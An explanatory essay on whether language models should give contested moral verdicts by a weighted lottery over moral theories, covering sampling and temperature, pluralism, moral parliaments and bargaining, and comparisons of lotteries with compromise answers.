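# Should a language model answer contested moral questions by lot?

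## What it means for a language model to answer by lot

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every piece that could come next, and software then picks one, usually by a random draw. That is why a chatbot can give different answers when asked the same question twice.

Developers could deliberately set the probabilities with which a model gives different answers to moral questions on which thoughtful people disagree. The model would sometimes give the answer that one moral theory favours and sometimes the answer that a rival theory favours. Every serious theory would then have some influence over what people hear, whereas a single compromise answer, repeated to everyone, might be no theory's first choice.

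### From scores to a reply

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, or punctuation mark. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains the arithmetic of choosing one. A model has a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and it computes a raw score for each of them from the text so far. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The software draws a token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then scores the whole vocabulary again.

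Their toy example is a customer-support system handling a refund request, with four candidate tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, and deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The software divides a line from 0 to 1 into segments as long as these probabilities, draws a number in that range, and picks the token whose segment contains it. The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output only looks random. Restarting the generator from the same starting value, with everything else unchanged, produces the same draw.

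Temperature is a setting, written *T*, that reshapes the probabilities before the draw. The software divides every score by *T* and then applies softmax:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the raw score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For the refund request, Hydari and Iqbal get these probabilities:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask to clarify | Deny |
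|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring token, while a high one spreads it more evenly across the alternatives. A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so at that setting software usually just picks the top-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

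Temperature cannot give a moral theory a chosen share of a model's answers. Dividing by *T* raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/*T*. The odds of looking up the order rather than escalating are about 3.2 to 1 at temperature 1, 10 to 1 at 0.5 and 1.8 to 1 at 2, and no setting makes escalation the more likely choice. Temperature therefore changes how much a model's answers vary, but not the ranking it learned in training. Users also cannot always control temperature. According to documentation from OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any value they set.

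A whole reply is a chain of these draws, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the chain. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 different sequences of just twenty tokens. For a moral question, the probability of a verdict matters much more than the probability of any particular wording. A verdict's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that reach it, however they are worded.

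### Policies and reward models

In machine learning, the rule that assigns these probabilities is called a policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the entire response. A policy can put all its probability on one action. One of Lambert's examples is a thermostat that turns the heater on with probability 1 whenever the room is below 70°F. A model that gives the same moral answer every time is therefore also following a policy, with all the probability on a single verdict.

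Developers change a model's policy by training it. In the method that gives Lambert's book its title, people compare pairs of responses, and developers use those comparisons to train a reward model, a second model whose output is a score for how much people would like a given response. Further training then shifts the policy towards responses that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started:

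maximise (average reward) − β × (distance from the starting policy)

The number β sets how heavily the distance counts. Developers usually train a reward model on general human preferences, but they could also build one for each moral principle, so that one scores responses for honesty and another for loyalty.

### The brother and the benefit

A moral theory is a general account of what makes acts right or wrong. Examples include utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on everyone's welfare, and duty-based ethics. A person can know all the facts of a case and still be unsure which theory is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats this as a separate problem from uncertainty about what will happen.

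Describing that kind of doubt requires two quantities. Credence is the degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that someone places in a moral theory. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option, expressed as a number where the theory allows it. Some theories do not allow it, or do not allow it easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists absolute moral constraints among the things that standard decision theory may struggle to accommodate. One quantity can also be high when the other is low. For example, a person may put high credence in a theory that barely distinguishes between two options, and low credence in a theory on which one of them is monstrous.

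Suppose a user writes that their brother is claiming a benefit he is not entitled to, and asks whether to report him. A duty-based theory favours reporting him, because he is taking public money he has no right to and his being family does not alter the duty. A theory centred on close relationships favours not reporting him, because people owe their siblings a loyalty they do not owe to a benefits office. An obvious compromise is to give him a month to put it right.

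A developer could have the model respond in any of four ways.

1. **Follow one theory.** The developer settles on the theory with the highest credence, a rule that philosophers call My Favourite Theory, and the model always gives its answer. If that is the duty-based theory, every user in this position reads "report him". The rival theory has no effect at all, even if its credence is only a hair lower.
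2. **Give the compromise answer.** Every user reads that they should allow the brother a month. Neither theory ranks this first, though both may find it tolerable.
3. **Give a survey answer.** The response sets out the case for reporting, the case against and perhaps the month's grace as well, then leaves the decision with the user.
4. **Draw by lot.** A lottery over theories picks one of the two theories at random, with set probabilities, and the model gives the answer that theory favours. Some users read "report him" and others read "don't". With only these two theories in the draw, nobody gets the advice about the month.

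What separates the lottery from the other three rules is easiest to see by asking *when* one judges the outcome. A theory's ex ante share is the probability, before the draw, that the model will give the answer the theory favours. The ex post result is the answer it actually gives, judged after the draw. When the model always follows the duty-based theory, that theory's ex ante share is 1 and the other's is 0. The compromise answer gives both theories a share of 0, which sounds harsh until one looks at the ex post result, an answer that both can live with. (A survey answer fits the scheme badly, because it mentions both favoured answers without giving either as the verdict.)

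Only the lottery gives both theories a positive share, but once the draw is made, its result looks exactly like that of the rule that follows one theory. A user who reads "report him" has received one-sided advice, and the chance that the reply could have been different does not help the brother. Each user gets a single draw, so the shares become visible only as proportions across thousands of users.

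### Variation by accident and on purpose

A language model's answers already vary without a planned lottery. The most obvious source of variation is the random draw of tokens. Wording is another, since a model computes its scores from the exact text of the prompt, so "should I report him?" and "should I turn him in?" can produce different scores. Even greedy decoding does not guarantee a fixed answer. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a server often processes one person's prompt in a batch with other people's, and that the size of the batch can change how the hardware groups and rounds its sums. This shifts the scores very slightly, which may be enough to swap two tokens that are almost tied, and every later token can then differ too.

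A few changed tokens may do no more damage in conversation than altering a phrase, but in an agent, a system that lets a model use tools and take actions, they can replace an order lookup with an escalation.

This kind of variation is accidental. If a model answered "report him" in 60 of 100 trials, that figure would reflect its training data, the phrasing of the question and the sampling settings, and nobody could defend it as the right figure. Deliberate randomization might produce the same record, but someone would have chosen the 60% for a reason they could state, such as having a credence of 0.6 in the duty-based theory. The proportion should therefore stay the same when a user rephrases the question without changing its moral substance, and change when the credences do. There is no reason to expect accidental variation to do either. An operator who records the random number generator's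 starting value can also rerun a deliberate draw later to check that it wasn't manipulated.

### When the model has to come down on one side

For a question typed into a chat window, an answer that surveys the competing views is a serious alternative to answering by lot, and training may already push models towards it. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, took 434 short questions on controversial topics and drew five responses to each from versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta. They used GPT-4 to sort the responses into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, most responses were a plain yes or a plain no. Afterwards, responses shifted markedly towards "both" and repeated samples agreed more often, so the variety appeared more within each response and less between responses.

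A survey answer, however, needs space and a reader who will make the decision. Some users want one word. An agent with the benefit office's reporting form open will either submit it or not, and if it doesn't, it has in effect followed the relationship-centred theory. A compromise is sometimes still possible, since the agent could draft a message to the brother and set a reminder for a month's time.

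In other cases, no compromise is possible. When two patients need the only available kidney, describing both claims does not decide who gets it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives language models such choices and finds that they express indecision far less often than human respondents do, even when the task explicitly permits it. The case for drawing lots is most pressing when a model must give a single verdict, though a developer could instead have it follow a fixed rule.

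### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers who study how models should handle disagreement mostly use terms from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic.

*Overton pluralism* takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model outputs all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The model can combine all these answers in a single response, which is the survey answer. Sorensen and colleagues concede that this only works with long responses.

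*Steerable pluralism* is the ability to faithfully reflect a chosen cultural, political or philosophical perspective. A steerable model instructed to answer as a duty-based ethicist would tell the user to report the brother. A lottery over theories requires this ability, because picking a theory at random is pointless if the model cannot then give the answer that theory favours.

*Distributional pluralism* means that a model is as likely to give each response to a prompt as a chosen reference population is. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that generates an opinion 70% of the time if 70% of the population holds it.

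This last kind looks much like answering by lot, but Sorensen and colleagues want it mainly for simulation. A researcher who is piloting a survey or modelling how a society behaves needs artificial respondents who disagree in the way that real ones do. Sorensen and colleagues also set out limits, which matter more when a model is advising someone about their brother. A model that matches a population will repeat harmful views as often as people hold them, although a filter for reasonableness might help. A general assistant such as ChatGPT has no obvious population to match, and for many open-ended questions nobody has data on how often people give each answer. They also regard randomness as undesirable wherever a model's behaviour needs tight control, such as in customer support.

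Matching a population's opinions and weighting moral theories by credence are different aims, and they can produce different probabilities. Suppose 70% of people would advise against reporting the brother. A distributionally pluralistic model would give that advice 70% of the time, but a model running a lottery over the two theories would give it half the time if its developer had equal credence in them. Some of the 70% may dread a family row or dislike the benefits office without holding any theory about close relationships. A pollster can measure how many people hold an opinion but not what credence a theory should get, so the developer has to argue for that number.

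The limits that Sorensen and colleagues describe therefore apply only in part to a lottery over theories. Such a lottery needs no reference population, but someone must still decide whose credences to use. A theory with a small credence and a terrible recommendation would occasionally be drawn unless someone excluded it first. The objection about tight control applies equally to both aims, because the user who asks about the brother gets an unpredictable answer either way.

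## How a lottery over moral theories works

The simplest lottery, which its proponents call the sortition model, needs only a list of moral theories and a credence for each. In the case of the brother and the benefit, suppose the developer has a credence of 0.6 in the duty-based theory, which favours reporting the brother, and 0.4 in the theory centred on close relationships. Software draws between the two theories just as it draws a token, so the language model advises reporting him 60% of the time.

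The developer only has to know which option each theory favours. Nobody has to work out how neglecting a duty compares with betraying a sibling. A theory with a credence of 0.49 can still be drawn when its rival has 0.51, and splitting utilitarianism into several versions doesn't change their combined chance of being drawn. Most of the objections arise because the draw ignores everything below the first choice in each theory's ranking.

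### Options that no theory prefers

Suppose a theory with a credence of 0.1 treats punching a stranger and leaving him alone as equally permissible, while every other theory permits only leaving him alone. If the lottery selects the first theory, the two options are tied. If the software breaks such ties with a coin toss, it chooses the punch 5% of the time overall. No theory ranks the punch above leaving him alone, and theories with a combined credence of 0.9 condemn it. The lottery therefore violates moral dominance, the principle that if one option is better than another according to at least one theory, and no worse according to the rest, one should choose it.

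One fix is a runoff. If the first theory drawn leaves several options, the software draws another theory and applies it to those left, repeating until one option remains. The punch then never happens, because the software eventually draws a theory that rules it out. A more elaborate version has three rounds, each with its own draw. The first round removes the options that the drawn theory forbids, the second removes those that its theory is neutral about, and the third removes all but the best according to its theory. If a theory would remove every remaining option, the software draws another.

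Redrawing settles ties, but it doesn't help when a theory scores one option only slightly above another. Suppose the permissive theory scores the punch at 0.0002 and leaving the stranger alone at 0.0001, while the other theories score them at 0 and 1,000. Dominance no longer rules out the punch, because one theory now ranks it higher, and the simple runoff selects it 10% of the time.

Another repair treats each theory as a point whose coordinates are the scores it gives to the options. With options A and B, three theories might be the points (1, 6), (5, 4) and (1, 2). The software draws the convex hull around them, which is the shape a tight rubber band would make. It then picks a random point strictly inside the hull and chooses the option with the higher coordinate at that point. In this example, A wins with probability 1/12 and B with probability 11/12. A dominated option cannot win, because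 every interior point gives some weight to every theory.

But the credences no longer affect the result. A is chosen one time in twelve whether the one theory that favours it has a credence of 1% or 90%. The method also needs all the theories' scores on a common scale, and a theory with very large scores stretches the shape in its own favour. For a developer who wants to give each theory a set share, this is worse than the ordinary lottery. It would be simpler to remove dominated options first and then run the ordinary lottery on the rest.

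### Bargaining before the draw

Other work adds negotiation. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed that a morally uncertain person imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop the idea and favour proportional chances voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Each delegate has one vote on each question. Before voting, delegates may trade votes across questions, agree to back a compromise, or propose a new option.

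Only the negotiation distinguishes this from the sortition model. It allows the draw to include the month's grace for the brother, although neither theory ranks that option first. Newberry and Ord expect even a large majority to make concessions, because a small minority's votes still have a real chance of winning.

Their example is Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She divides her credence among four views, which gives a parliament of 100:

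| View | Delegates | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare: only human welfare counts | 40 | Pork pie |
| Vertebrate Welfare: pigs count, clams hardly at all | 30 | Linguine |
| Animal Welfare: pigs and clams both count | 10 | Lentil curry |
| No Pork: eating pork is always wrong | 20 | Linguine or lentil curry |

Under My Favourite Theory, Kira chooses the pork pie, even though she has 60% credence in views that forbid it. If she instead chooses the option most likely to be permissible, she picks the clam linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Under the sortition model, she gets the pork pie 40% of the time, the linguine 40% and the lentil curry 20%, if a coin toss settles No Pork's tie. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly settle on the lentil curry. Three of the views have strong reasons to bargain against the pie, Animal Welfare has a strong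 reason to bargain against the linguine, and no delegate strongly objects to the curry.

They admit that the case is too sketchy for a formal verdict, but their informal verdict also has a problem. Kira would enjoy the lentil curry least, so Human Welfare ranks it last. If dinner is the only question before the parliament, Human Welfare's 40 delegates do better by refusing every deal that ends in lentils and keeping their 40% chance of pie. They would give up that chance only in return for votes on some other question. The parliament would therefore settle on the curry only if it were also voting on other questions, and the example doesn't include any.

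Some deals do work within a single decision. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) replace delegates with lottery tickets. Each theory's chance of winning equals the decision-maker's credence in it, and the ticket holders can make contracts before the draw. In one of their cases, water is about to flood two mineshafts, one with ten giraffes inside and the other with twenty canaries. Blocking either shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns those in the other. Blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. The decision-maker's credence is split evenly between a view on which all the animals' lives count equally and a view on which a canary's life counts for a quarter of a giraffe's.

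Without a contract, the lottery has an expected value of 15 on the equal-status view (half of 10 plus half of 20) and 7.5 on the hierarchical view (half of 10 plus half of 5). Leaving both shafts open is worth 18 on the first view and 9 on the second. (The paper's table has 16 and 8, which doesn't match the number of animals saved, but both are still higher than the lottery's values.) The ticket holders therefore agree to leave both shafts open whoever wins.

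### A lottery that never takes place

Newberry and Ord don't want Kira to hold an actual lottery. If the parliament really drew lots, an option that almost every delegate opposed would sometimes win, and Newberry and Ord concede that the procedure may look less appealing after such a result. They therefore adopt a change that Bostrom had already suggested. The delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but these delegates are imaginary, so we can assume that they don't.

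The twist makes no difference when the delegates agree on a compromise, because the real lottery would have produced the same answer, but it matters when they can't agree. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless a bystander pushes a man called George into its path. The bystander has a credence of 0.1 in a theory that recommends pushing him and 0.9 in one that forbids it. The delegates have nothing to trade, so under a real lottery the bystander pushes George one time in ten. With the twist, the bystander never pushes him. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about this case, with one finding randomizing plausible and another finding it "wildly unattractive".

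The same twist looks worse when the credences are close. If the two theories about the brother had credences of 0.51 and 0.49, and no compromise were available, the less likely theory's ex ante share would fall from 0.49 to 0. The parliament would then give the same answer as My Favourite Theory. The less likely theory keeps its influence over negotiations but loses its guaranteed share of the answers, which was the reason for considering a lottery.

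Bargaining theory gives some support to the real draw here. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral theories as parties to a negotiation and apply the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for predicting a fair deal. Take two theories that disagree about two options, and let each theory score its own choice 1 and the other 0. Failure to agree leaves both with 0. If the first theory has credence *p* and gets its way with probability *q*, the formula picks the *q* that maximises

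q^p × (1 − q)^(1 − p)

The maximum is at *q* = *p*, which is the sortition model. When there is no middle option, the bargain is a lottery weighted by credence, and the as-if version discards that lottery.

Misleading the delegates can also make them vote badly. Suppose Kira's parliament reaches no deal and the No Pork delegates, who find both alternatives acceptable, vote for lentil curry. The count is then 40 for pork pie, 30 for linguine and 30 for lentil curry, so pork pie wins although 60 delegates think it impermissible. If the pie's opponents had known that the option with the most votes would win, they could have all voted for linguine. They saw no need to, because they believed the vote was a lottery, in which splitting their votes would not raise the pie's chances.

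Critics can fairly call the twist ad hoc, because it uses a lottery to justify the bargaining and then drops the lottery when its result is unwelcome. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider changing their own scheme in a similar way, so that the decision-maker takes the most probable option once the contracts are in place. They reply to the charge that the change is ad hoc by arguing that a theory of moral uncertainty is meant to recommend a concrete plan of action, and an undrawn lottery doesn't do that. They leave open which version is better.

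Their reply has some force for a person beside a trolley, but much less for a language model. "Draw a number and give the corresponding answer" is a concrete plan, and a developer has to give the model a policy that assigns probabilities anyway. A better defence of the twist is that some ex post results are too bad to risk. That is a reason to exclude those results, but the brother's case doesn't obviously involve any, since either answer is respectable.

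Removing the draw does not guarantee consistency either. Newberry and Ord give an example with three equally credible theories, which rank three options A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If asked to compare two options at a time, a model using the as-if vote would always recommend A over B, B over C and C over A.

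*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) uses the as-if lottery in a proposed AI system, the Automated Moral Parliament, which has delegates for deontology (duty-based ethics), utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate consists of three models: a generator that writes an answer fitting the delegate's theory, a modifier that rewrites the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator that scores the results from 0 to 1. The delegates are supposed to act as if proportional chances voting will decide, but the system actually multiplies each score by the credence in that delegate's theory, adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total. This is neither a lottery nor a plurality vote, and if a theory's favourite answer always comes second, the system never gives that answer.

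Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators. They showed Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 moral questions with answers and human-chosen scores for each theory, then had them score 20 more. The total squared error was lower than for versions that had seen no examples and gave a single moral score: 2.98 instead of 4.60 for Claude, 3.39 instead of 12.23 for Bard, and 3.78 instead of 10.6 for ChatGPT. Much of this improvement comes from how the comparison was set up, because a single number can't match three different target scores. The test didn't cover bargaining, and the system didn't include a draw.

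### One decision with unequal stakes

The punching example, with its scores of 0.0002 and 1,000, illustrates a wider problem. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online discussion of Bostrom's proposal, gives the simplest case. When there is only one decision to make, the parliament picks option A over option B if A is a tiny bit better under one theory, even if A is vastly worse under another theory that is slightly less probable.

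A real lottery does somewhat better, since at credences of 0.49 and 0.51 it would pick B almost half the time. But it still ignores how much is at stake under each theory, so swapping the stakes would leave the probabilities unchanged.

A lottery could give a theory more tickets when it has more at stake, but someone would then have to compare the theories' scores, which the lottery was meant to avoid. It isn't clear, for example, how to convert an absolute ban on eating pork into units of welfare. An extreme theory that hardly anyone believes could also win most of the draws. Newberry and Ord imagine a view on which killing any insect is as bad as killing a person. They use it against the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness, which multiplies each theory's score by its credence and adds up the results, but a lottery that weights tickets by stakes would have the same problem.

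Vote trading is a more promising reply. In Bostrom's illustration, someone with a credence of 0.9 in egoism and 0.1 in total utilitarianism lives selfishly but gives part of their income to reducing existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates have given up their influence on other decisions in exchange for these donations. Trading requires more than one decision, and a person on their deathbed may have only one left. One suggestion in the online discussion is to have the delegates agree on a rule for all decisions before they know which ones will arise.

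That would be odd to ask of a person, but a developer does something close to it when setting a model's policy for questions nobody has asked yet. Under a trade, the theory centred on close relationships could have a much smaller share on questions about tax returns and a larger one on questions about siblings. Shares would then vary by topic, but each theory's overall influence would still reflect its credence. Newberry and Ord point out that deciding narrowly misses worthwhile trades, while one decision covering everything is too complex to guide anybody. A developer could reasonably settle for a few dozen broad topics, although nobody has shown how to work out the trades.

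### Right 26 per cent of the time

A simpler objection is that the lottery is a poor way of being right. Suppose five theories have credences of 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10 per cent, each recommends a different answer, and exactly one of them is true. Always following the leading theory gives the right answer with probability 0.4. The lottery gives it only when the draw happens to land on the true theory:

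0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.26

The same calculation applies to guessing the colour of balls drawn from a jar. If 40% are red and no other colour is as common, the best strategy is to guess red every time. Guessing each colour as often as it occurs produces more mistakes.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the aim is to maximise the chance of a correct answer and that every error counts equally. Someone with that aim shouldn't use a lottery, but they shouldn't always use My Favourite Theory either, because theories can agree. Kira's leading theory supports the pork pie, but the pie has only a 40% chance of being permissible, against 50% for the linguine. A developer who wants to give each theory some influence has a different aim, and accepts the drop of 14 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer to achieve it.

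The jar comparison is also slightly misleading, because each guess about a ball concerns a new ball, whereas the same moral theory is presumably true every time. Over a thousand questions on which the five theories all disagree, always following the leading theory has a 40% chance of getting every answer right and a 60% chance of getting them all wrong. The lottery gets about 400 right if the leading theory is true, about 200 if either of the 20% theories is, and about 100 otherwise. Its average is still 260, but it is practically impossible for it to get every answer wrong. A developer has a reason to accept the lower average if they think repeating the same moral error to every user would be much worse than making scattered errors, but not if they care only about the number of mistakes.

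### Dividing answers like money

When what is at stake can be divided, a decision-maker can give each theory its share without a draw. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine Jane, who is giving away her fortune and is torn between a theory that recommends deworming pills for children abroad and one that recommends local soup kitchens. They think she should split the money in proportion to her credence in each theory, and they note that some large philanthropists appear to do something similar with billions of dollars. Each theory then gets its share in the actual outcome as well as in expectation.

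Tossing a weighted coin for the whole fortune would produce the same expected spending on each cause as splitting it. If a theory values each extra dollar equally, the coin and the split are equally good under the Nash formula. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin, and they count this against the formula.

Although a single answer to the user with the brother is like the coin, ten thousand answers to different users approximate the split. With a credence of 0.4 in the relationship-centred theory and a separate draw for each user, "don't report him" would come up about 4,000 times, with a roughly 95% chance of a total between 3,900 and 4,100. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a similar defence of randomizing, in which many people each toss a coin and their choices add up to a split. They set it aside because it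 uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a problem of coordination between people. That objection doesn't apply to a developer, whose single policy covers all ten thousand conversations.

A large set of answers can therefore count as a divisible good, at least for the purpose of sharing influence between theories. The developer could divide it exactly without a lottery by assigning six answers in every ten to one theory and four to the other, though users who discovered the order could exploit it.

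Unlike dollars, answers aren't all worth the same. A question about reporting a brother may matter far more than one about a white lie, so giving each theory the same number of answers needn't give each the same influence. Answers can also work against each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor who divides her money between promoting births and preventing them, so that the two halves cancel out, even though spending it all on malaria nets would have been better according to both of her theories. A model that told half its users to vote for a law and half to vote against it would waste its influence in much the same way. Advice about separate families mostly avoids this problem, since one man's reporting his brother doesn't undo another man's decision not to report his.

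Theories with absolute prohibitions are harder to accommodate. In a variation on the trolley case, the bystander could dangle George's legs over the track, which would save one of the two strangers and leave George alive. Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that this violates George's rights rather than partly respecting them. Likewise, advising against pushing George in nine conversations out of ten would do little to satisfy a theory that forbids pushing him.

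## When a lottery serves the theories better than a compromise

Both theories might tolerate giving the brother a month, but that doesn't settle whether the month is better than a lottery. The answer depends on how much each theory likes the month. Suppose that each theory scores the three answers from 0 to 10, with these illustrative numbers:

| Answer | Duty-based theory | Relationship-centred theory |
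|---|---|---|
| Report him | 10 | 0 |
| Don't report him | 0 | 10 |
| Allow him a month | 4 | 4 |

If a model draws between the first two answers at even odds, the outcome is worth 10 half the time and 0 the other half under the duty-based theory, an average of 5. The average is also 5 under the relationship-centred theory. The month is worth 4 under each theory, so the lottery is better under both. If the month were worth 6 under each, it would be better than the lottery.

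These verdicts don't require weighing one theory against the other, because the lottery is compared with the month on each theory's own scale. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, uses the same kind of comparison to argue against My Favourite Theory, the rule of always following the most credible theory. Suppose someone has equal credence in two theories and is about to read an argument that will slightly favour one of them. They will then choose between an option worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on its rival, and an option worth 4 on both. My Favourite Theory always selects the first option. Before the argument is read, that plan is worth between 3 and 4 on each theory, so always taking the second option is better on both. The sortition model makes a similar mistake when the month is worth 6 on both theories, because it leaves the month out of consideration.

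With uneven odds, the lottery can be better than the compromise under one theory and worse under the other. If the model advises reporting the brother 70% of the time, the lottery averages 7 under the duty-based theory, which makes it better than the one-month compromise. It averages 3 under the relationship-centred theory, where the compromise is worth 4. At 60%, the averages are 6 and 4, so the lottery and the compromise are equally good under the relationship-centred theory.

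Adding theories can lower the lottery's average score under all of them. Suppose three theories each score a different answer at 10 and the other two theories' top answers at 0. A lottery with equal chances then averages 3.3 under each theory, so a compromise that scores 4 under all three is better. With ten such theories, the lottery would average 1, and any compromise scoring more than 1 under all of them would be better. But a theory often scores the others' top answers above 0. If the three theories scored each other's top answers at 2, the lottery would average 4.7 and be better than the compromise that scores 4.

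### A line between two verdicts

In general, a lottery beats a compromise for every theory when, for each theory *i*,

p(1) × u(i, 1) + p(2) × u(i, 2) + … > u(i, compromise)

p(1) is the probability that the model gives the first answer, and u(i, 1) is theory *i*'s score for that answer. In the brother's case, *p* is the probability of "report him", and *c* and *d* are the duty-based and relationship-centred theories' scores for the month. The two conditions are then 10*p* > *c* and 10(1 − *p*) > *d*. Some value of *p* satisfies both only if *c* + *d* is less than 10. If *c* and *d* are both 4, any *p* between 0.4 and 0.6 satisfies both conditions.

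A graph can show this, with the duty-based theory's score on the horizontal axis and the other theory's score on the vertical axis. "Report him" is at (10, 0) and "don't report him" is at (0, 10). Every lottery between them lies on the straight line joining the two points, with the even lottery at the midpoint, (5, 5). If a month is worth (4, 4), it falls below the line, and the lotteries between (4, 6) and (6, 4) are better for both theories. If it is worth (6, 6), it lies above the line, and no lottery between the two verdicts can beat it for both.

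The developer can also include the month in the lottery. Suppose the month is worth 6 to each theory, and the developer wants the duty-based theory to average 7. A 70/30 lottery between the two theories' favourite verdicts does this but gives the relationship-centred theory only 3. If the model instead advises reporting in a quarter of conversations and allowing a month in the rest, the duty-based theory still averages 7 and the relationship-centred theory gets 4.5. A lottery between only the favourites can therefore miss the best mixtures. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes the same geometry in reinforcement learning, where fixed policies are the corners of a shape and randomized policies are the points between them.

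Newberry and Ord use a similar graph to defend their moral parliament. They point out that maximising expected choiceworthiness tends to pick one of the extremes and can never pick a compromise below the line between them, while a parliament can, and they count this in the parliament's favour. But if the compromise is (4, 4), at least one theory does better under the lottery at any odds, because two shares that add up to 10 can't both be 4 or less. As with Kira's lentil curry, that theory's delegates would want something on another question in return for accepting the compromise, unless they dislike risk. The ability to pick a compromise below the line is therefore a weak reason to favour bargaining when a lottery is the fallback.

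### Averaging before or after the draw

When the theories disagree about a lottery, a developer who wants to rank it against the month needs some way to combine their scores. Let *f* be a function that turns a list of scores into one number, such as their sum. The developer can apply it to the averages, or apply it to each possible result and then average:

Ex ante: f(E[r1], …, E[rn])

Ex post: E[f(r1, …, rn)]

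Here r1 is the first theory's score for the model's answer, and E means the average over the draw. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where a system pursues several goals at once, call the first version scalarised expected returns and the second expected scalarised returns.

Under the ex post formula, some fixed answer is always optimal. Each answer has a single value of *f*, and a policy's score is the average of those values, weighted by the probabilities:

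p(report) × f(10, 0) + p(don't report) × f(0, 10) + p(month) × f(4, 4)

A lottery's expected value is the average of its answers' values, weighted by their probabilities, so it can't be higher than the largest of those values. Choosing by lot can therefore at best match always giving the answer with the highest value.

The ex ante formula averages the scores first. If *f* is concave, meaning that its value at an average is at least the average of its values, a mixture can score higher than any of the answers in it. An even lottery and the month show what happens with three common choices of *f*:

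| Choice of *f* | Lottery, ex ante | Lottery, ex post | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Minimum | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Product | 25 | 0 | 16 |

The minimum is the score of the theory that does worst. Before the draw, each theory's expected score is 5, so the minimum is 5. After the draw, one theory always has 0, so the minimum is 0. The product also falls to 0, because the other theory's 10 is multiplied by 0. The product isn't strictly concave, but its square root is concave and gives the same ex ante ranking. The month involves no draw, so its expected and final scores are the same under either formula.

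The ex ante formula doesn't always favour a lottery. A 70/30 lottery has a minimum of 3, so the month wins on that measure with 4, but the lottery wins on the product, 21 to 16. If the month is worth (6, 6), it beats the even lottery on all three measures.

The sum gives the same result either way, and the lottery's total of 10 only ties with always reporting and never reporting. Weighting the theories by credence breaks the tie. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, always reporting scores 7, the 70/30 lottery 5.8, the month 4 and never reporting 3. Choosing the option with the highest weighted sum therefore means telling everyone "report him", as My Favourite Theory does.

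Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a whole model that affects many people in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They describe the model by its impact, a list of numbers giving the average effect of its choices, and assume that each person's welfare is linear in that impact. The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, and a weighted sum of welfare is highest at a corner, where the model makes a fixed choice on every question (ties aside). A random dictatorship follows the preferences of one person picked by lot. For two people, its expected impact lies on the line between their ideal corners, so a weighted sum can't rank it above the best corner. However, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under a random dictatorship, which would matter if advocates of each moral theory supplied that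 theory's scores.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximizes a single score that adds up over time, always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, explain that this guarantee can fail when a nonlinear function combines the scores for several objectives into one. Their result doesn't show whether a developer's training objective rewards randomizing in practice.

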